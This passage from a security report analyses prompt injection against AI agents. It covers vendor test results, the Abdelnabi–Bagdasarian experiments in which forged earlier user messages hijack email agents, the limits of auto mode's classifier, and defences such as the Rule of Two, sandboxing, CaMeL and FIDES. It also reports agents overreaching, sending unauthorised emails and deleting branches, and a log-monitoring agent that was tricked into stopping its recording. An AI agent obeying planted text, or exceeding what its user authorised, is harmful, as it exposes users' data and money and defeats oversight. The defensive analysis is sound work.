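The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, makes the strongest claim about these results, based on the zero result in the July browsing test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a more modest claim in its title, based on the Gray Swan results.

Recent test results support the optimism. Without safeguards, the share of browsing attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.70% in one generation of Opus models, and rates fell on the other surfaces too. The safeguards stopped all the remaining attacks on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the test environments out of training, so the models had not memorised them. It also selected environments in which the agent always saw the attack, so the agent did not pass by failing to read the page. In September,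 auto mode again blocked every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, this time in 110 environments.

But the attackers had only ten attempts per scenario, compared with 200 in the coding test. Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, attackers might still break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios in ten attempts (at 95% confidence). In the September test, attackers succeeded once against Fable 5, after a classifier had handed the task to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

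The browser attacks were probably not designed for the defences they faced. Anthropic called the July browsing test adaptive, but said in September that it had developed the attacks in the 110-environment version while testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had revised them to get past Opus 5 or auto mode. Stronger attacks can change results considerably, as in the coding tests, where better training for the attacker raised its success rate against Opus 5 with probes from 0.39% to 18.21% of attempts. Anthropic's September card has no comparable browser test with a stronger attacker.

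Outsiders also had little chance to attack Opus 5 directly before Anthropic published the July system card, and the company was then still setting up the model's bug bounty. The June 2026 card includes a section on a live bug bounty, but the September card for Fable 5.1 does not. Anthropic chose the environments and attacks for its own browsing test, although a program scored the results.

The claim also fits poorly with the attack on Claude for Chrome that Zenity demonstrated at Black Hat two weeks later. That attack may have used an older model or different settings, so it doesn't refute the test result, but it shows that a product can remain vulnerable while its developer reports zero successful attacks in testing. The forged click in the same extension is another reason for caution, because a browser agent can act for an attacker without reading any injected text.

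An attack success rate close to zero can still matter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% rate, from Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk. In October 2026 five security experts said in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* that no model is infallible and that companies must build security around the model. All five work for firms that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in this view. One of them, Adrien Merveille of Check Point, described an unnamed company that used agents to look for attacks in its security logs. Intruders put an instruction in a logged part of their web requests, and the agent stopped recording their activity.

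Auto mode stopped nearly all of a set of good attacks that people had probably developed against an earlier model. This result is useful to anyone worried about hostile pages aimed at agents in general, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved, because someone could spend weeks attacking auto mode specifically, and the result doesn't show what would happen then.

### The argument that agents may always be fooled

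Better models and tests might eventually answer those doubts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that part of the problem would remain. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether an agent should act on a request depends on the context, and the wording alone can't settle it.
2. An attacker can make a harmful request appear to come from a legitimate context.
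3. The agent can't check every claim about the context before it acts.
4. If a legitimate request and an attack look identical to the agent, it has to treat them the same way.

They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

### Does legitimacy depend on context?

Suppose the shop's agent reads an email that says, "The manager has approved this refund." The agent should pay if this is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it may flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions, where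 those conditions become the authority that the user has given the agent.

Researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test whether filters can judge legitimacy from an email alone. In each pair, one email falsely claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, while the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

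This supports the premise, but the test was hard for the filters because they weren't given the user's request. It also required them to make a distinction that a defence may not need. If the user wanted only a summary, the agent shouldn't reply to either email. Wording still helps against cruder attacks, including most of the malicious injections that Google found on public web pages.

In a second experiment, two agents received the emails and could also see the user's request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore made little difference, and most of these failures were overreach by agents that replied too readily. The system prompt encouraged this by telling the agent to send emails directly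 when appropriate and never to ask the user first.

The strongest objection to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's premise is that many tasks have a simple context. Summarising an inbox, for example, never requires the agent to send anything, whatever the emails contain. They accept that separating data from instructions is justified for simple uses. Their premise matters most for agents with broad authority, such as one that a user has told to "deal with" the day's mail.

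### Can attackers fake the context?

In the paper's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make another copy of Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 emails, and a judge model explained after each failure what had gone wrong. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to include a forged earlier message from the user, which the agent then treated as the user's own instruction.

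The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore prepare an email on one model and send it to a victim who uses another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also claim that an attacker can succeed without faking any facts about authority, by persuading the agent that the action serves the user. Their evidence for this is weaker. The method rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes broke its instructions by claiming that the user had agreed. They treat the result as exploratory.

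The test made faking easier than it might be elsewhere, because the attacker knew the agent's system prompt, the agent couldn't check with the user, and the attack counted as a success if the agent just sent an email. An agent that sends an unnecessary acknowledgement might still refuse to send money. A forged message can also be easy to detect outside the model, because the email software can check whether the user ever sent it. The 96.7% figure is weaker evidence for these reasons, but an agent that relies on its own reading of the email is still vulnerable.

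Anthropic's behavioural tests found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so ordinary injection benchmarks may miss this weakness.

### Can the agent check?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list several ways to check a claim, including asking the user, consulting records and using cryptographic proof of who sent a message. They argue that each method can check only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims.

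A deployer can answer that the agent needs to check only the conditions for the actions it can take, not every claim an attacker might invent. If the shop pays refunds only when its own records show a returned parcel, an invented story in an email won't trigger a refund. But some requests depend on facts that aren't in any record, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged, and the agent can't check those. A general assistant will face many more of these cases than an agent with few actions and good records.

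Clear limits also help without any checking. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an outside message the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. This shows that clear limits reduce overreach, but the scenarios contained no attacker, so they didn't test whether limits stop a forged approval.

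A history of legitimate requests had a similar but weaker effect. In 300 other scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that exceeded its authority when it had no history with the sender, and 7.0% when it had seen earlier, permitted requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who can shape that history could use it to make a later harmful request seem normal.

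### What "always" means for attack rates

The last premise follows from logic. If a legitimate request and an attack give the agent exactly the same information, including the results of any checks, the agent acts on both with the same probability, *p*. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

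The agent can set *p* to zero and never carry out an attack of this kind, but it will then also block every legitimate request that looks the same. The proof therefore does not mean that half of all attacks succeed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also state that the proof does not show that such identical pairs exist in every deployment. A trustworthy check that can tell the attack from the legitimate request removes the problem for that pair.

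The success rate of attacks depends on how many requests are ambiguous and how the agent handles them. Suppose a shop's agent receives 1,000 refund requests a day, and the shop's records settle all but ten. If the agent pays all ten, every attack among them succeeds. If it passes them to staff instead, no attack can succeed by exploiting the ambiguity, and at most ten honest customers wait longer.

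Let *q* be the share of ambiguous requests that are attacks, *L* the loss from carrying out an attacker's request, and *B* the cost of delaying an honest customer. Holding these requests costs less than granting them when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. If a refund is £80 and a delay costs £4 in staff time and annoyance, the shop should hold ambiguous requests when more than about one in 21 is an attack. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the customer database, *L* is so large that the agent should hold almost every ambiguous request.

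So "always" is compatible with very low attack success rates, including the zero in Anthropic's browser tests. But a system with a low attack success rate may also block actions that users wanted, and Anthropic's browser results don't include how often auto mode does this. Until a developer reports both rates for the same configuration, a buyer can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

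## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A deployer can't reliably stop every injection, so it should assume that some will succeed and limit the damage they can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the use of plausible lies to manipulate people. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It listed ordinary office chores and also told the user's AI assistant that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests.

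According to OpenAI, filters on incoming text usually miss attacks like this because they have to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Even a good filter gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from attacks that succeed despite detection. If the shop's payment software caps refunds at £400 a day, attackers can take at most £400 a day, however many emails fool the model and even if nobody notices the attack.

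### Sources, sinks and privileges

OpenAI combines this approach with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes harmful when an attacker influences it. In the ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research, the source was the user's inbox and the sink was the tool that opened web addresses. An attacker needs both, so a deployer can list an agent's sources and sinks, look for routes between them, and close each route at whichever end inconveniences users less.

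Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. David C describes a simple version for language models, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger can ask a shop for a refund but can't issue one, so an agent that has read a stranger's email should only be able to file a refund request. Other software or an employee would then check the order and decide.

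Two controls enforce such limits on the machine itself. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files, programs and network addresses that its operator allows. Outbound network control limits which outside servers a program can contact, and so where it can send data.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for the risk of data theft, which is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three. A single connector can provide them. For example, the connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read comments that anyone can post publicly, open private code, and publish changes containing that code.

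Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities quickly, usually by closing the route the data left by. But no supplier can close that route for users who combine tools from different companies, and Willison advises those users to avoid the trifecta altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

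- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers anything that alters the world outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with approval from a person or another reliable check.

An email assistant, a coding agent and a travel booker would all normally fail both tests:

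| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Ways to send data or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Incoming mail | The user's inbox | Sending and deleting mail |
| Coding agent | Web pages and other people's code | Private code and credentials | Running commands, uploading code |
| Travel booker | Travel sites and reviews | Passport and payment details | Booking, paying, filling in forms |

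Meta describes three ways to fix the email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with most of the inbox, and an attacker could still use a friend's hacked account. It could run without any real private data, which is useful only for testing. Or it could require the user to approve any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Most people would choose the last, but the assistant may still be able to delete mail. The Rule of Two covers deletion, but the trifecta doesn't, because no data leaves the inbox.

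The gap matters more for the coding agent. Willison describes an attack by PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which hidden text on a web page got the agent to collect credentials and private code and send them out through a browser. Blocking outbound traffic would have prevented the theft, but it would not stop planted text from making the agent delete the project, as some injections Google found on public web pages were meant to do. An agent can also delete work without being attacked. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server.

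For a coding agent that works inside a company's own systems, Meta keeps properties B and C and removes A. Software checks who wrote each piece of data and lets in only data from trusted authors, and people review anything it wrongly excludes. This suits a company that writes most of its own code, but it is much harder for a small team whose product depends on hundreds of public packages written by strangers.

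The travel booker has to read the web and know the user's details, so Meta restricts C. The user confirms every reservation or payment. The agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself, because an address can carry stolen data. A hostile page could still steer the agent towards an overpriced or fake hotel, and if the user confirmed the booking, the attacker would get the user's money without stealing any data.

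Following the Rule of Two doesn't make an agent safe, as Meta acknowledges. For example, the rule doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers, which were the main danger when the shop's second bot sent a customer to a fraudulent returns page. It also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss memory attacks like those Zhang and colleagues tested. A deployer should therefore treat memory as untrusted if the agent wrote any of it after reading a stranger's text.

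Meta allows an agent to make one-way changes to its properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. Any planted text stays in the agent's context after the switch, so the deployer would also have to stop the agent from altering or deleting anything in those systems.

Both tests give only a yes or no, so they don't distinguish an agent that can refund £5 from one that can refund £50,000. The deployer still has to decide what limit to set on each capability.

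### Controls that bound the damage

Short-lived credentials limit how long attackers can use an agent's access and what they can reach with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and other Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only at installation. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

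A credential that worked for one order and expired after ten minutes would have exposed much less. The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, so the company can cut off one agent without stopping the others. Software should check permission at every call, because the reason for an approval stored at start-up can lapse while the agent is still running. Even with these measures, an injection can lead an agent to misuse a credential while it is valid, so the credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime.

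Read-only access is a sensible default, with permission to change things added for particular tasks. In another of the agencies' examples, a company lets an agent that installs security patches write to every part of its computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. If it could write only where patches go, it could have installed the patch but not deleted the logs. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, though, because a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings can also reveal them.

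A list of allowed destinations restricts where an agent can send data, but the entries have to be narrow. The Superhuman email assistant leaked messages through an approved Google domain, and allowing a whole file-sharing service would be just as risky, since an attacker can open an account there. The shop should list only the specific address or account the agent needs, and use a gateway to block and record all other traffic.

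If a shop caps the refunds its agent can issue each day, an attacker can take at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. At £400 a day, an attack over a three-day weekend could cost £1,200. The shop needs a cap on total refunds as well as one for each customer, because an attacker can open many accounts. On the day after a faulty batch of products goes out, legitimate refund requests will exceed the cap, and staff will have to approve the rest.

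Running an agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, limits what they can reach. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, describes several versions. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container on the same machine. A tool called nono blocks access to sensitive folders and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. Sandboxing is optional in the coding agents Sophos describes, so a deployer may have to turn it on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that its containers are "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also protects very little if the deployer puts powerful credentials inside it and leaves the network open.

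Reversible actions give the deployer time to notice a mistake. The agent can move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and the shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions that a company can restore, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. Backups need the same protection, since an agent that can delete the backup can make any change permanent. Reversibility doesn't help against data theft, because data that has left the system can't be recovered.

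### OpenAI's comparison with a human support agent

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer support employee who can give refunds and gift cards. Customers will sometimes lie or make threats to get them. The employer trains its staff but expects some to be fooled, so its software limits how much each customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls they would place on a human in the same job and then apply them to the agent.

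This is a good starting point, especially for businesses that already have such controls, but AI agents differ from employees in ways that call for tighter limits. A trick that fools one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, whereas a second employee may see through it. An employee who gets the same odd request 50 times in an hour will also probably mention it to someone, which an agent may not do. The shop should therefore cap the total that all copies of its agent can pay out, and send an alert when refunds rise suddenly.

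OpenAI's example of such a control is Safe Url. Most of the attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT are attempts to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to a third party, and most fail because the model refuses. Safe Url is designed to catch the remaining cases by detecting when the assistant is about to transmit information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

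The same check covers pages that the Atlas browser opens and searches that Deep Research makes. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that uses a similar method, detecting unexpected communication and asking for the user's consent.

Safe Url guards a sink, so it doesn't need to detect the attacker's text. But it still has to detect outgoing private information, and OpenAI's post doesn't report how often it misses some or interrupts legitimate requests. It also protects only against leaks, and an attacker who wants the agent to delete a file or buy the wrong ticket may not need to leak anything.

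### How auto mode checks actions

Auto mode replaces most of the approval prompts in the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that one layer checks what the agent reads and another checks what it does. Auto mode's results against browser attacks were among the strongest in Anthropic's tests.

The incoming layer is a probe that scans every tool result, such as a web page or the contents of a file. If the text looks like an injection, the software adds a warning and passes both to the agent. The outgoing layer sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

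1. Tools that only read, such as file searches, run without further checks. So do narrow actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review and undo them through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. A classifier judges everything else before it happens, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

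By default, the classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted, and users can add other destinations. More than 20 rules define what it blocks, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, turning off logging, or skipping a review. It allows these actions if the user clearly authorised them, but a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole group of branches.

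The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Even if an instruction planted in a tool result hijacks the agent, it doesn't reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action. If text on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger's server, the classifier only has to recognize that the user never asked for that.

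With this design, if the agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The design also relies on the user's messages containing only the user's own instructions. If a user unknowingly pastes an instruction from a web page, as in the attack by Greshake and colleagues, it would reach the classifier as the user's own.

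To save computation, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it also raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

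When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. If 0.4% of tool calls are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, but each usually requires only a retry.

The classifier is still a form of detection, although it examines actions instead of incoming text. Unlike a spending cap, it can misjudge an action. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, therefore recommends continuing to run the agent in an isolated environment.

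### How well people review an agent's actions

Many of these controls ask a person to approve an action, so their value depends on how carefully people review the requests. Anthropic's account of auto mode's design reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only 1% were dangerous.

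Anthropic tested carefulness more directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. 13.6% of them refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

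In these results, human review would also have added little to auto mode. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the classifier missed, so the testers and the classifier did not fail independently.

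The experiment may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment where approving the command could not damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic check works better than manual review. But neither point easily explains the decline over a session, which matches how many users respond to repeated prompts. Of active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% had created a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Frequent prompts can therefore leave users with less protection than a few well-chosen ones.

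A sandbox can lead to fewer approval prompts, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include a figure for how many prompts a sandbox avoids, so a deployer should count prompts per task with and without one.

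Approval prompts work best for actions that are rare, potentially damaging and hard to undo, and that the person has enough information to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real customers. The shop should ask an employee before its agent changes a supplier's bank details, deletes customer records, sends personal data to a new recipient or exceeds the refund cap. It shouldn't ask before every order lookup, because staff would stop reading the prompts.

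The permission prompt should show the recipient, the amount and the data that will leave, taken directly from the tool call. The agent's own explanation isn't reliable, since a hijacked agent would explain the action in the attacker's favour. Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each step may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach, not safety, but they show that people read plans.

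### What governments recommend

In a December 2025 assessment for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C prioritizes limits outside the model and leaves each business to decide which tasks are too risky to give a model. He also warns companies about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. His recommended steps do not include human approval.

The Five Eyes guidance from May 2026 is stricter about which tasks agents should do. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The UK centre wrote it with five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. If the shop followed the guidance literally, it could not let an agent handle refunds, which involve money and customer records.

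Yet the same document recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents may add little if they all run on the same model. A person's approval is more useful if the deployer rarely asks for it, but the document's advice on approval doesn't discuss this.

In later advice, published in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and access. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve their actions. Someone who uses a coding agent all day and approves every action would face the long run of approval prompts that made Anthropic's testers less careful.

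NIST has so far published less for companies that deploy agents. In January 2026 it asked industry and researchers how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor their access (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). Most respondents asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new system, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

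NIST is already working on such extensions. Its control overlays will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a page updated on 20 October 2026, lists the agent overlays only as proposals. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last in the release order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027.

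On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include least privilege, computers discarded after one use, and network access limited to listed addresses and routed through a monitored gateway. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their own restrictions.

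These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but can also apply to deployers. Under them, a "control incident" is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and an attacker's planted text counts as an instruction. If the shop's agent obeyed a hostile email, that would therefore not be a control incident, though the shop would need many of the same controls.

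TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, criticises the practices for another omission. They recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the identities and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism fits the Five Eyes scenario of the purchasing agent, where the attacker's payments looked legitimate because they came from a trusted identity. The shop can get independent evidence from its payment provider's log, which its agent can't edit.

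## Keeping untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions

A spending cap or a sandbox limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still misuse its remaining access. Other designs try to keep untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. They either fix the actions before the agent reads the text, or track the text through the system and block dangerous actions that it influenced. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so the defence doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

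### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes requests between them and keeps the untrusted text in named variables.

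Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

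If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out because it has no delete function. Its summary may repeat the instruction, but the privileged model never reads the summary. The privileged model can safely read only output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. The OpenClaw agent that veganmosfet attacked lacked this rule, so instructions in a planted email could reach the main agent through a restricted agent's summary.

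Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if any later feature passes untrusted text to the privileged model. It also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from a hostile page.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six patterns based on the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what an agent can do.

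| Pattern | How it works | Example | What the agent loses or the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A support bot sends a link to the customer's last order | The bot can't do anything off the list or respond to what an action returns |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | An assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss | The agent can't change its plan, and a hostile calendar entry can alter the email's text |
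| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | An agent finds this month's invoices among many files | Only the restricted answers reach the later step, and a hostile file can pass itself off as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two-model pattern | An assistant finds an address in an email and writes to it | The planner can't react to the text, and an attacker can change the address |
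| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | A program formats the schedule and sends it | A hostile calendar entry can still alter the email's text |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | A sales bot looks up car prices, then answers without seeing the customer's attempt to get a discount | The reply can't take account of anything else in the message |

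These restrictions suit narrow jobs. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. A shop's bot could be allowed only to show an order's status, start a return or call a member of staff. No message could then make it change a bank account, but any customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for a person.

### How CaMeL works

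*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that extends the code-then-execute pattern by recording where each value came from. In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Willison explains this example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

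The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a program. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL then runs the program:

1. An interpreter, software that carries out the program step by step, fetches the notes.
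2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name. The program can require a particular format, such as a valid email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so the address counts as coming from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow reading notes, but allow sending email only to a trusted recipient.
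5. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a small quarantined model on the user's computer could do it. The company hosting the privileged model would then never see the notes.

### A poisoned notes file

Suppose an attacker can edit the meeting notes. The result depends on what the attacker changes:

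| Change to the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to delete the user's files | Nothing, because the program has no delete step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The two-model pattern sends the document to the attacker, while CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user |
| The payroll file's name in place of the document's | CaMeL stops the email only if its policy and tags say that Bob may not read the payroll file |
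| The name of another document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document |

Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in the two-model pattern. The attacker can't alter the plan but can alter a value that the plan uses, such as the address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as preventing unauthorised data flows when an attacker changes a recipient or a file name. For file names, this is true only if someone has recorded who may read each file.

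CaMeL also can't distinguish Bob's real address from a false one, because either would come from the same notes. If Bob isn't among the user's known contacts, CaMeL prompts the user for approval even when nobody has tampered with the file, and the user has to check whether the address is right.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), tracks data more generally by giving each piece two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

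When the agent derives something new from several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. If z comes from x and y, then:

- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may read both x and y may read z.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it.

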